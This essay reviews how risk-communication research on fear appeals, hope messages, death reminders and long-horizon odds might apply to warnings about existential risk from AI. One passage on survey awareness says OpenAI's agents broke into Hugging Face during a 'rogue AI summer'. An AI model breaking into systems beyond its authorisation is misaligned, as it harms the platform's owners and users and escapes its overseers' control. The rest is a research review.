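# Adapting risk communication, motivated-reasoning and public health techniques to messages about existential risk from AI

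## Why AI risk messages borrow from other fields, and what has to carry over

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction or permanently and severely damage humanity's prospects. Some AI researchers, company heads and campaigners consider it one of the most serious dangers of the century. Others think it is unlikely, incoherent, or a distraction from harm that AI already causes. This unresolved dispute matters for risk communication because a technique that gets people to take a warning seriously may work just as well when the warning is wrong.

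Risk communication is the study and practice of telling people about dangers. It developed around hazards such as cigarettes, floods, radiation and disease, and its practitioners learned early that an accurate warning can fail. People may overlook the warning or be unable to picture the danger. Some dismiss it through motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to favour the conclusion they prefer. People who want action on AI face the same obstacles, and several have proposed borrowing the remedies.

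### The proposal

Seth Baum, who directs a think tank called the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, worked out the idea in two papers about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. In *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (2018) he started from the tobacco industry's campaign to sow doubt about the link between smoking and cancer, and asked whether AI companies might do the same for their own products. At the time he found only hints of it. His second paper, *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), took countermeasures from research on false beliefs, above all false beliefs about global warming. Five of them are meant to stop misinformation from spreading:

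- Educate prominent voices. Baum's model is the effort to teach climate science to television weather presenters, who know weather but not necessarily climate, much as most AI researchers know narrow systems and not superintelligence.
- Make misinformation costly to a reputation. The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler sent letters to randomly chosen US state legislators, warning them what a fact-checker could do to their standing, and the recipients were less likely to make false statements.
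- Put pressure on companies that mislead, through their customers or their staff. Google employees had recently campaigned with success against the company's part in Project Maven, a defence project.
- Draw journalists towards questions that are really open, such as the proper role of regulation, so that "both sides" coverage does not revive settled ones.
- Set legal requirements. Baum doubts that this would work for AI: *United States v. Philip Morris*, in which the courts held tobacco companies liable for deceiving the public, ran from 1999 to 2009.

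Four more are meant to correct misinformation once people believe it:

- Build agreement among experts, then publicise it.
- Address people's motives for disbelief, for instance by affirming their sense of self-worth alongside the unwelcome news, and by keeping the subject out of party politics.
- Inoculate people, that is, warn them of a misleading argument and refute it before they meet it elsewhere.
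- Explain at length why a false claim is false and what is true instead.

Baum admits that the ideas about prevention are more speculative than those about correction, which researchers had mostly studied. His paper on scepticism also advises the AI field to recognise that others may exploit honest doubts for political ends, and to ask companies not to do so. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, adopted most of these ideas in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a survey of objections to AI risk. He also demanded that developers, not their critics, carry the burden of proof.

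Baum ranks the relevant audiences roughly by importance, with the groups that might build superintelligence at the top and the lay public at the bottom. Yampolskiy hoped to reduce scepticism "at least amongst artificial intelligence researchers". Neither was writing mainly about the public, so a campaign addressed to voters needs its own evidence.

The word "misinformation" is also a problem, because correcting someone presupposes that the corrector knows the answer. Baum notes that the evidence that vaccines do not cause autism is compelling, whereas most disputes about superintelligence remain unresolved. His example of a plainly false claim is the psychologist Steven Pinker's remark that, as far as he knew, nobody was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can reason across many domains), when a survey had counted 45 such projects. Baum therefore describes how to reassure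 people who overrate the risk as well as how to persuade people who dismiss it. Yampolskiy abandons that neutrality. He finds it hard to see how an intelligent person could study the best literature and stay unconvinced. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, later sorted objections by the type of "mistaken thinking" involved, which assumes the point that sceptics contest.

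### Six good practices and the evidence behind them

Yampolskiy also passes on six "good practices" for introducing general audiences to AI risk. In paraphrase:

1. Guide the audience in thinking about the question for themselves, but stress that it is a technical one.
2. Cite credible people who have spoken about the risk, such as Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and Bill Gates.
3. Refer to earlier technological dangers and revolutions, such as nuclear energy and the Industrial Revolution.
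4. Leave out science fiction, unless the gain in engagement should outweigh the loss of credibility.
5. Avoid overly vivid or grave disaster scenarios.
6. Do not stay with abstractions such as "optimization", although they can make a speaker seem credible.

Yampolskiy credits the list to a 2016 survey by Ben Garfinkel, Allan Dafoe and Owen Cotton-Barratt. He reports no sample, design or numbers, though the wording suggests that someone measured engagement, perceived importance and credibility. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the fourth practice is based on a large difference or a handful of answers. For his broader claim that most ways of communicating AI risk are effective and do not backfire, he cites a single experiment, which a blogger ran on his own readers.

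Some statistical terms help in judging it, and most of the research in this field. A randomised trial assigns people by chance either to a message or to a control group. The groups then differ at the outset only by luck, and if a later gap is too large for luck, the message probably caused it. The effect size *d* puts such gaps on a common scale:

*d* = (average of treated group − average of control group) ÷ standard deviation

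The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread. Researchers usually call a *d* of 0.2 small. At that size, the average treated person scores higher than about 58% of the control group, and a trial needs roughly 400 people in each group to detect the effect reliably. A meta-analysis pools many trials into one weighted average, which is more precise than any single trial but shares their flaws, including publication bias, because journals tend to publish trials that found an effect and not those that didn't.

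*AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016) reports the experiment, which Scott Alexander ran on readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex. He assigned them to one of five essays by the last digit of their birth date. Four essays argued that AI is dangerous, and the fifth, about whether we live in a simulation, was the control. He mainly asked how concerned they were about AI risk, on a scale from 1 to 10. Concern rose by 0.5 points on average. The four AI essays together raised concern more than the control did, and about two-thirds of the effect remained after a month. Alexander gives no standard deviation, but if it was 2.5 points (a reasonable guess for a ten-point scale) and the essays caused the whole rise, *d* would be 0.2.

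The sample is the bigger worry. Only about 2% of these readers had never heard of the AI risk debate, and 60% called themselves at least fairly familiar with it. One commenter counted 3,627 people who answered the first questionnaire and 2,347 who returned for the second. Another objected that participants could recognise the control essay and might have raised their answers to please a writer they liked. Alexander replied that some readers of the control essay had seemed puzzled about its link to AI, which slightly weakens the objection.

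A long essay can probably move the willing readers of a sympathetic blog by half a point, but the experiment doesn't show that most strategies work. It doesn't support the six practices either, since the four AI essays differed considerably in style and Alexander detected no difference in their effect. A later test even points against the practices on vividness. The Effective Altruism Forum post *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* draws on that test to recommend vivid stories that focus on people, though it grants that this can go too far.

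### From hearing a warning to acting on it

The blog experiment measured concern, one stage in how people respond to a message. The earlier stages are awareness (having heard that AI might cause extinction) and belief (thinking it possible or likely). Concern means being worried about it when asked, and the next stage, salience, is how high the issue ranks among the other things a person thinks important. The last two stages are support for a policy and action, such as writing to a politician, donating or changing one's vote.

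A message can succeed at one stage and fail at the next. People can believe in the risk without being concerned about it. A commenter who went through Alexander's data found four people who gave the maximum score to each of three claims, that human-level AI would arrive within a century, that it would turn hostile and that it would win, but rated their own concern at 1 or 2. Other commenters guessed that these people were fatalistic or trusted that clever people were already working on the problem. Concern also doesn't guarantee salience, because people can easily tell a pollster that extinction is worrying and then go back to thinking about everyday matters. The stages don't always occur in order, either. In American polling from 2023, about half of adults backed a pause on AI research, while roughly seven in ten said that they worried little or not at all about AI in daily life. Support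 without worry may be shallow and may not survive an argument about costs.

The gap before action troubles campaigners most. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), from advocacy and campaign organisations, argue that messages centred on existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation. They think this is partly because people avoid thinking about death and because the messages don't refer to the listener's own life.

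Their paper dates from November 2025, and the starting point may have changed in 2026. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns on the subject, asks Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century, and counts people as aware if they name AI without prompting. The share was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in December 2025. The latest figure is 34%, reported in the Observatory's post *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. It comes from after what the post calls the "rogue AI summer", when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

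With 300 respondents, chance can shift such a figure by about five points either way. So a rise of ten points since December is probably real, at least among people who answer surveys on Prolific, the paid panel the Observatory uses. The panel is not a random sample of the US public, and the author warns that some participants clearly did not take the questions seriously. He suspects that the summer's incidents and faster AI progress caused the increase. The timing fits, but the survey cannot separate the possible causes.

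The 34% also mixes awareness with belief, because someone who has heard the argument and rejects it will not list AI. The survey question does not measure salience, because it asks people to think about extinction before they answer. Surveys usually measure salience with an open question about the most important problem facing the country, to which people might answer prices, health care or immigration instead of AI. In December 2025 Otto, who posts the results for the Observatory, still thought majority support was unlikely for regulation aimed specifically at extinction risk rather than, for example, job losses. The awareness series cannot show whether the summer made AI risk a leading concern for many Americans, and so ended the low salience that much of the borrowed advice assumes.

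### Hazard and outrage

The work of Peter Sandman, an American risk communication consultant, shows how much salience matters for the choice of method. In the 1980s he began to describe risk as the sum of hazard and outrage. Hazard is the harm that a danger can be expected to do. Outrage covers everything else that makes people fearful or angry about it, including whether they chose it, whether it is familiar, who controls it, whether it is fair, and whether they trust those in charge. Often one is high when the other is low. For example, driving kills many people but upsets few, while a waste site that harms almost nobody can draw crowds of upset residents to a public meeting.

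When the hazard is low and outrage is high, Sandman recommends outrage management, which consists largely of listening, conceding what is true and sharing control. When both are high, he recommends crisis communication, which means helping frightened people bear their fear and act sensibly. When a serious hazard leaves people unmoved, he recommends what he calls precaution advocacy. This audience is bored and will give a speaker very little time, so messages must be short, interesting and emotionally engaging, and build on what the audience already cares about. Campaigns for seat belts and flu vaccines are typical examples.

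Most proposals to borrow from public health treat AI as a case for precaution advocacy, which assumes that the hazard is high and outrage is low. Sceptics deny that the hazard is high and think the alarm needs managing instead. Sandman's scheme can't be used to settle this disagreement because it takes the size of the hazard as an input. The assumption of low outrage is also unsafe. Outrage may be low while most people know AI as a familiar, useful chatbot that they chose to open, but a system that a few companies build in secret and that nobody voted for has many of the features that raise outrage. A run of alarming incidents can draw attention to those features, and precaution advocacy would then be the wrong approach because the audience would already be frightened.

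### What has to carry over

A technique that worked in anti-smoking campaigns did so under certain conditions, and a few of these determine whether it has much chance of working for AI risk. The entries below are rough judgements, and those on party politics refer to the United States.

| Risk | Personal protective act? | Past event to point to? | Expert agreement? | Known probability? | Partisan split? | Messenger without a stake? |
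|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | Yes: quit | Yes: millions of deaths | Very high | Yes, from long-term studies | Small | Yes: doctors |
| Vaccination | Yes: get the dose | Yes: past epidemics | Very high | Yes, from trials and monitoring | Yes, wider since COVID-19 | Mostly: family doctors |
| Floods | Yes: insure, prepare, leave | Yes, often local | High | Roughly, from flood records | Small | Yes: weather services |
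| Climate change | Weak: one household changes little | Partly: heatwaves, storms | Very high on the human cause | Ranges, with uncertain extremes | Large | Mostly: climate scientists |
| Nuclear war | Weak: shelter | Partly: Hiroshima, Nagasaki, near misses | High on effects, low on likelihood | No | Moderate, over arms policy | Some: physicians |
| Extinction from AI | None obvious | No, only smaller incidents | Low | No | Weak up to 2023 | Few |

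Existential risk from AI looks most like nuclear war and least like smoking. This makes it harder to apply techniques from other fields, because much of the best experimental evidence comes from health behaviour, where a person can act immediately and benefit from it. Messages about nuclear war can also use photographs of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, while AI risk has no comparable images.

Experts agree less about AI risk than about climate change. Surveys of AI researchers find widely scattered estimates, and Baum doubts that they will converge as they did for the climate. Global warming rests on physics that can be demonstrated in a laboratory, whereas forecasts about superintelligence depend on concepts of intelligence that nobody has clearly defined. This also leaves the probability of an AI catastrophe unknown. A campaigner can tell a householder how often the river floods, but has no comparable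 record for AI.

The lack of a partisan split is the one entry in the comparison that favours AI risk messages. The forum post *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, written after the early misbehaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, says that half of the American public grew more doubtful about human-caused climate change as the evidence strengthened. According to the post, views on AI were still weakly held and did not follow tribal lines. In 2018, Baum was encouraged by early AI bills with sponsors from both parties. Both observations are old, and a split could have opened since. If AI has stayed out of party politics, techniques for getting past partisan defences are less useful, and it is more urgent to avoid creating a split.

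Finding credible messengers is a harder problem. Outside scientists assessed the dangers of tobacco and climate change, but Baum writes that many of the people who understand AI best are also building it, as though the agronomists who grow tobacco had done the research on cancer. He expected this overlap to provide a lasting supply of persuasive sceptics of the risk. He also reports suspicions that technologists voice concern to look responsible and keep regulators away, which can undermine their warnings. People who issue warnings from outside the companies have interests too. Yampolskiy, for example, declares in his acknowledgements that, as an AI safety researcher, he would benefit if the field flourished.

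## Fear appeals and the need for something to do

A fear appeal is a message that describes a threat to motivate a recommended response. For example, some cigarette packets show diseased lungs and urge smokers to quit. Warnings of extinction from AI describe a far larger threat, but many recommend nothing the listener could do.

Researchers have argued since the 1950s about how people respond to frightening messages. *Appeal to fear in health care* (Simpson, 2017) describes a 1953 experiment in which Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach found that a mildly frightening message changed attitudes more than a very frightening one. They described three defensive reactions: people avoided thinking about the topic, became hostile to the communicator, or forgot and played down what they had heard.

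### The extended parallel process model

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why some fear appeals work, others do nothing and a few make matters worse. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) describes it as the most widely accepted framework for such messages. The model distinguishes two ways of coping with a threat. In danger control, people deal with the danger, usually by doing what the message recommends. In fear control, they try to reduce the unpleasant feeling without addressing the danger. Which one they do depends first on how they judge the threat, and then on how they judge the recommended response.

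Take an invented message: "AI systems may soon be much smarter than we are, and they could kill everyone, including you and your family. The companies building them do not know how to prevent this." The reader makes four judgements:

1. Severity: how bad would it be? Nothing could be worse than this, so the message does well.
2. Susceptibility: how likely is it to happen to me? The message offers only "may" and "could". Readers who think the danger remote feel little fear, lose interest and never get to the remaining judgements.
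3. Response efficacy: is there something that would prevent it? The message names nothing, and its last sentence implies that even the experts have no answer.
4. Self-efficacy: could I do it? There is nothing to do.

A reader frightened by a message about flu could book a vaccination, but this message offers no comparable action, so the model predicts fear control. The better the message works at the first two steps, the stronger that defence should be. Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard (2021) list four forms of fear control in *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*. Readers of a message about AI might close the page (avoidance), refuse to think about it (suppression), tell themselves that someone clever will fix the problem (reappraisal) or decide that the whole thing is exaggerated (denial). They might also attack the source, for instance by accusing AI companies of advertising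 their products as all-powerful. The few readers of Scott Alexander's blog who expected a catastrophe but reported almost no concern may have been controlling their fear in one of these ways.

Honest disagreement can look the same as denial. Moussaoui and colleagues counted people as in denial if they agreed that information about heart disease, cancer and their risk factors "has been exaggerated". That measure is reasonable when the evidence is overwhelming, but someone who gives the same answer about extinction from AI may have studied the arguments and found them weak. A campaigner who attributes every rejection to fear control will never learn that an argument was bad.

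Tests don't always support the model. Moussaoui and colleagues randomly assigned 230 people in Mexico and Chile to three versions of a Red Cross course on healthy living. One version described only the threat, and the other two added practical advice before or after it. The versions did not differ significantly in people's intention to change their habits, their confidence that they could, or their defensive reactions. With about 77 people in each group, the trial could have missed a small effect, but it gives no sign that adding advice to a frightening message makes a large difference.

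### How well fear appeals work

The largest meta-analysis, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), pooled 127 papers with 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. It compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one or none. The average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour was *d* = 0.29, which means the average person in the frightened group scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group.

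Messages with an efficacy statement (a sentence saying that the response works or that the reader can carry it out) had an effect of *d* = 0.43, compared with 0.21 for those without one. This supports the weaker version of Witte's idea, that efficacy helps, but counts against the stronger version, that fear without efficacy backfires. In 21 samples that compared at least three levels of fear, Tannenbaum and colleagues found that the most frightening messages did no better than the moderate ones (*d* = −0.05). If the same holds for AI, making an already frightening message about extinction more frightening would not make it more effective.

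Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, reached a more negative conclusion from only six studies. They included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy in every combination and measured behaviour. Threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31), and efficacy did so only when threat was high (*d* = 0.71). They concluded that nobody should use threatening messages unless a pilot study has shown that the intervention raises efficacy.

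The two teams disagree partly because they measured different outcomes. Attitudes are easier to change than behaviour, and most of the samples in the larger analysis had no measure of behaviour. Tannenbaum and colleagues also had to compare messages with and without efficacy statements largely across different studies, whose topics and audiences varied. Peters and colleagues avoided that problem because their six experiments randomly assigned people to each combination of threat and efficacy. But six studies can easily miss a small effect, so their failure to find one when efficacy was low doesn't prove that there is none. An effect of 0.21 on mostly attitudes and intentions is compatible with little or no effect on behaviour.

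Leaving efficacy out of a message is also different from addressing an audience that feels helpless, as two experiments in the database of Tannenbaum and colleagues illustrate. In one, a frightening message urged people with bulimia to seek help. When it said that asking for help would be easy, more people did so than in the comparison group (*d* = 1.40), and when it said that this would be hard, fewer did (*d* = −0.60). Each comparison had only 22 people, so the exact figures are unreliable. The other experiment promoted tetanus vaccination, and there the fear appeal worked about equally well with an efficacy statement (0.52) and without one (0.59). Most people presumably already know that they can get an injection. Hardly anyone knows how to prevent an AI catastrophe, so AI messages are probably more like the discouraging bulimia message than the tetanus message without an efficacy statement.

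Simpson criticises Tannenbaum and colleagues for merging attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and for not reporting behaviour separately. The second complaint seems mistaken, since an appendix to their paper does this. His stronger objection is that they compared frightening messages with less frightening ones, so a campaigner can't use their result to judge whether fear works better than a different method.

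Their conclusion that fear appeals never backfire also needs care, because it is about averages over many studies, and an individual appeal can still backfire. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes a study in which Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed people images of sick children to promote vaccination. The images strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

Evidence on behaviour is limited even where researchers have run many trials. Carey and colleagues pooled 13 experiments on road safety messages, with 3,044 people. The messages clearly frightened people, with a correlation of 0.64 between seeing one and feeling fear (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). But the correlation between seeing a message and driving outcomes was 0.03, which chance could explain. These outcomes were mostly what people said they would do, plus some simulator and video tests.

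Limbu and Huhmann (2024), in *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, reviewed 54 papers with 27,323 participants. Of the 38 that tested people's intention to get vaccinated, 18 found a significant increase. They call actual vaccination an underexplored outcome and ask future studies to measure it. Counting significant results is a crude method, because a small study can miss a real effect. The review also includes many experiments that described the harms of not vaccinating rather than the benefits of vaccinating, and these messages may not have frightened anyone. Still, vaccination is about the best case for a fear appeal, because the remedy is effective, quick and usually free, yet researchers can say very little about whether fear gets people to take it.

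### Fear and hope in climate messages

Climate change is a closer comparison to AI risk than vaccination is, because one person can do little about it. Fear appeals seem to work less well for climate change. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, pooled 158 comparisons with 19,736 people, looking only at intentions and behaviour. The overall *d* was 0.31, but it ranged from 0.55 for cancer to 0.06 for environmental and social topics. Tannenbaum and colleagues had found 0.24 for a similar category, but the true value could be close to zero or nearly twice as large. An AI campaigner who expects the average result from health research is probably too optimistic.

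Two small Dutch experiments on climate risk and saving energy, both in the database of Tannenbaum and colleagues, suggest that fear can make people pay closer attention to the proposed remedy. In one, fear improved attitudes when the arguments for the remedy were strong (*d* = 0.47) and worsened them when the arguments were weak (*d* = −0.27). In the other, fear helped equally whether the arguments were strong or weak. The comparisons had 40 to 54 people each, so the evidence is tentative.

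Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole (2009) found that frightening pictures made climate change seem important to people in Britain but also made them feel unable to do anything about it, a combination that is risky according to Witte's model. Their work is often quoted in favour of hopeful messages, but when Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding (2016) gave people either good or bad news about carbon emissions, the good news left them less motivated to act, apparently because it made them less worried. In a trial of climate messages in 63 countries, negative emotion was also the best of eleven approaches at getting people to share information on social media.

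"Hope" in this debate can refer to two messages. One is that the problem is already shrinking, which gives people a reason to relax. The other is that a remedy would work if people adopted it. Only the second message raises response efficacy, and it gives people a reason to act.

### The Oxford study of fear and hope about AI

The most direct test for AI comes from a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, whose author posted a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum as Johanna. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems might cause a catastrophe, either because people misused them or because they got out of control. The fear article dealt only with the risks. The hope article emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article began with fear and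 ended with hope. Afterwards participants reported their emotions and answered questions about AI:

| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| Perceived existential risk, from 1 to 7 | Highest after the fear article, then the mixed one, then the hope one |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI, as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines | Higher than in the control group after all three articles; no significant difference between the articles |
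| Support for a six-month pause on some AI development | The fear article had the strongest effect |
| Intention to read or talk about AI risk | Slightly higher after the fear article and the hope article |

The fear article changed the extremes of the risk scale most. Among its readers, 9% called the existential risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who called it extremely low was a third of the control group's. Johanna's analysis suggests that fear raised perceived risk, but that the article's lower credibility limited the increase.

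Average support for regulation was highest after the hope article, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. An automatic summary under the post nevertheless reported that hope "creates greater support for AI regulation". Readers of the hope article thought regulation would be more effective and found the article more credible, which accounted for at least part of its success. Feeling hopeful did not itself seem to help. People who felt more fear were more likely to support regulation, as one would expect if fear motivates people.

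Hope reduced support for the pause, while fear increased it. Perhaps readers who have just learned about promising safety work see less need to stop. If so, campaigns for a pause and for a regulator may need different messages, even though both address the same danger.

These results fit Witte's model well, but they are weaker evidence than they look. Johanna randomised which article people read but not their belief in regulation, and people who already favoured regulation may have been more inclined to call it effective. She also used only one article for each emotion, so, as a commenter pointed out, some other feature of the articles could have produced the differences. She says that this was her first study of the kind, that she tested too many things without robust hypotheses, and that she had trouble choosing the statistical analysis. With that many tests, a few results will usually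 look significant by chance. The rise in perceived risk is the finding most likely to replicate, because it appeared in all her measures of existential risk.

### Do reminders of death make people reject the message?

Some campaigners think extinction is a bad subject because people are reluctant to think about death. Trippenbach and colleagues partly blame this reluctance for the weak response to extinction messages. The idea goes back to terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s. They argued that people control their fear of death by believing in something that will outlast them, such as a nation or a religion, and feeling that they meet its standards. A reminder of death should therefore make people push the thought away at first, and later defend their beliefs and self-esteem more strongly.

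A warning about extinction from AI should be an especially harsh reminder of death, since extinction would also destroy listeners' nations, religions and descendants. On this view, listeners protect themselves by dismissing the warning or by holding on to a belief it threatens, such as faith in technological progress.

The theory's best-known experiments ask people to write about their own death and then judge an essay that criticises their country. In the original studies, people who had thought about death judged the critic more harshly. Later studies have cast doubt on this core effect. In Many Labs 4, 17 laboratories repeated one of the classic experiments with 1,550 people and could not reproduce the result, whether or not they followed advice from the original researchers. Bjørn Sætrevik and Hallgeir Sjåstad (2022) also failed to find the effect. Supporters of the theory have disputed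 the Many Labs team's analysis. The effect may still exist under conditions nobody has identified, but that possibility is a poor reason to tell campaigners not to mention death.

Fear appeals allow a more direct test, because many of them mention death anyway. Tannenbaum and colleagues found the word in 89 of their 248 samples and checked three predictions:

- Mentioning death should help when the recommended behaviour raises self-esteem, as exercise might.
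- It should hurt when the message asks people to give up something that they take pride in, as some young men do in fast driving.
- It should work better after a delay, once people have stopped pushing the thought away.

They rejected all three because the confidence intervals (the ranges that probably contain the true averages) overlapped. That is a strict rule, since two averages can differ by more than chance usually allows even when their intervals overlap. The averages do differ in the direction the theory predicts. When people had to give up a source of pride, messages that mentioned death had an average *d* of −0.11, against 0.48 for those that didn't, although the second figure comes from only six samples. When researchers measured the outcome on the same day, messages that mentioned death averaged 0.16 and those that didn't averaged 0.34. Two weeks or more after the message, those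 that mentioned death averaged 0.35.

So a mention of death may weaken a message somewhat, particularly at first and for people whose pride is at stake. If that is right, AI developers are more likely than the general public to react defensively to talk of extinction, because they are being asked to see their life's work as a threat to everyone. This is speculation, since none of these experiments involved AI.

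The experiments that did involve AI give little support to the idea that the public rejects extinction messages. Readers of Alexander's essays became more concerned, and most of the increase lasted. The fear article in the Oxford study raised perceived risk more than the gentler ones did, and Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi also found that reading about existential risk from AI made people more worried about it. But all these participants had agreed to read what they were given, so the experiments don't show how many people would choose to read such messages. Outside an experiment, people who dislike the subject can scroll past the headline. Moussaoui and colleagues left avoidance out of their study because it is difficult to measure in an online survey.

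### When nobody can act alone

The fourth judgement in Witte's model is self-efficacy. No ordinary person can make AI safe alone, and a message that claims otherwise will not be credible. The usual substitute is collective efficacy, the belief that people can achieve something by acting together. For AI, this means believing that a policy would reduce the danger, that enough people could get a government to adopt it, and that one's own contribution would help.

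The belief that the policy would work may matter most. Bigsby and Albarracín separated two kinds of efficacy statement that Tannenbaum and colleagues had combined. Fear appeals had a *d* of 0.35 when they included a statement that the recommended response works and 0.18 when they did not. Telling people that they were able to carry out the response made no difference (0.29 with this statement, 0.31 without). If this applied to AI, a campaigner could concentrate on showing that a law or treaty would reduce the risk, without having to persuade readers that they are powerful. The Oxford result on regulation also suggests this.

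Bigsby and Albarracín's results call for caution. About 80% of the comparisons concerned health, where people usually know how to do what the message recommends. Reassuring them that they can do it adds little, but that doesn't show the ability is unimportant. Bigsby and Albarracín also found only one experiment that varied the two kinds of statement independently, so most of their evidence comes from comparing different studies. Their results also overlap heavily with those of Tannenbaum and colleagues, since both papers started from the same list of studies and Albarracín worked on both.

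More basically, nobody knows whether any particular AI law would prevent a catastrophe. Trials can measure how well a vaccine works, but there is no comparable measurement for a licensing scheme or a treaty. Campaigners may not need to oversell the remedy, because Bigsby and Albarracín found that messages which cast doubt on the recommended response still had a *d* of 0.23, no worse than messages that didn't discuss whether it worked. So a campaigner could probably say "this law would help, but it may not be enough" without ruining the message. Accurate precedents can help too. For example, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although those chemicals had fewer uses than AI and were easier to replace.

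The request to the reader should also be small and definite. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' analysis, fear appeals that asked for a single act had an effect size (*d*) of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for those that asked for repeated action. "Phone your representative about this bill before Thursday's vote" is a single act, while "get involved in AI safety" could go on for years. Evidence that other people are phoning may persuade readers that calling is worthwhile, but it could also persuade them that their own call isn't needed. A campaign should therefore explain why one more call matters, perhaps because the representative is undecided or few voters have phoned about the issue.

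Some audiences don't need a substitute for self-efficacy. A legislator can introduce a bill, an official can demand a safety test, and an engineer can refuse to work on a system or report a concern. Baum put the people who might build superintelligence at the top of his list of audiences because of their influence over the outcome. They are also the easiest to give something to do along with a frightening message, but if terror management theory is even partly right, the message should let them keep their pride in their work.

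## Making a remote or unlikely danger easier to grasp

People who think a danger is unlikely to reach them have little reason to ask what they could do about it. This is a bigger problem for warnings about AI than for most others, because the catastrophe has never happened, nobody knows when it might, and few people can imagine everyone dying. Researchers who study road accidents, floods and climate change have tried to make remote dangers easier to grasp by stating the odds over a longer period, relating the event to people's own lives, and looking for ways to make very large numbers meaningful.

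### Stating the odds over a longer period

People often ignore a danger if its probability is low enough, even when it would ruin them. *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1978) describes an experiment in which people ran an imaginary farm and could insure it against five hazards. Each policy cost $500, slightly more than the average loss it covered. When a hazard had a 25% chance of costing $1,980, 73% of people bought insurance. When it had a 0.2% chance of costing $247,500, which meant losing the farm, only 33% did. Economic theory predicts the reverse, because insurance is most valuable against losses that people cannot afford.

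Slovic and colleagues thought the same habit helped to explain why so few Americans wore seat belts. The chance of a fatal accident on any one car trip was about 1 in 3.5 million, and every safe trip taught drivers that they could have done without the belt. But the average American made about 800 trips a year, or 40,000 in 50 years of driving. The chance of at least one accident over all those trips is

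1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

where *p* is the chance on one trip and *n* is the number of trips. The part in brackets is the chance of getting through one trip safely, and raising it to the power *n* gives the chance of getting through all of them. For a disabling injury, which happened on about 1 trip in 100,000, the answer is 33%. For death it is about 1%. In the same way, a 1% chance of a flood each year becomes a 26% chance of at least one flood in 30 years, because 0.99^30 is about 0.74.

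In one study, 79 people, most of them students, read the odds of harm from driving either for a single trip or over a lifetime. Only 4 of the 41 people (10%) who read the single-trip odds thought the information would change how often they wore a seat belt, while 39% of those who read the lifetime odds expected to wear one more often. Support for a law requiring belts or air bags was 54% in the single-trip group and 78% in the lifetime group. However, the single-trip group also read that belts were "just not necessary", while the lifetime group read that wearing them was important, so the advice may have mattered more than the odds.

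A larger test for the US government had discouraging results. Schwalm and Slovic (1982), in *Development and Test of a Motivational Approach and Materials*, randomly assigned 285 people to eight groups. Five groups saw or heard announcements that one American in three would suffer a serious injury over a lifetime of driving. The others got a seat-belt message without these odds, a drink-driving message, or nothing. A month later, 31% of the group with the most exposure to the lifetime odds said they wore seat belts more often, compared with 6% of the group that got nothing.

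A parking attendant also checked which participants actually wore seat belts. Belt use rose from 14% when people arrived at the first session to 29% when they left the last, but it rose most in the group that got no message. Schwalm and Slovic thought the participants might have noticed the attendant. The magazine article *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity* (Allman, 1985) later quoted Slovic calling the effort "one more flop" and reported that he now favoured laws requiring people to wear seat belts.

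Later experiments on insurance had better results. Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, gave online participants $95 or its equivalent in an invented currency. In each of 15 rounds, people chose between paying a small premium and running a 1% risk of losing nearly half the money. One participant in 100 played for real money. Some were told the risk was 1% per round or year, and others that it was 26% over 30 rounds or years. In three experiments with about 4,200 people, the 26% figure raised the share who paid for protection by 12 to 15 percentage points, from a baseline of between 56% and 62%. Among 1,019 people who lived in flood-prone areas, it raised the share by only 6 points, from a baseline of 72%.

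The effect hardly faded over the 15 rounds, even when no flood came. Still, 15 rounds on a computer are a poor test of how people would behave over 15 years of paying premiums without a flood. The premium in the basic version also equalled the average loss, so people who declined it were not making a mistake. Stretching the period changed people's choices, but this doesn't show that it improved them.

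A campaigner could borrow the method and say that a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe each year means about one chance in four within 30 years. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the chance is the same every year and that somebody knows what it is. Neither is true of AI. The chance is presumably zero until someone builds a sufficiently capable system, and after that it might rise as systems become more powerful or fall as people learn to control them. The public may also notice that the chance changes. In an article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, Chaudhry and her co-authors warn that people may give less weight to such figures if they believe this.

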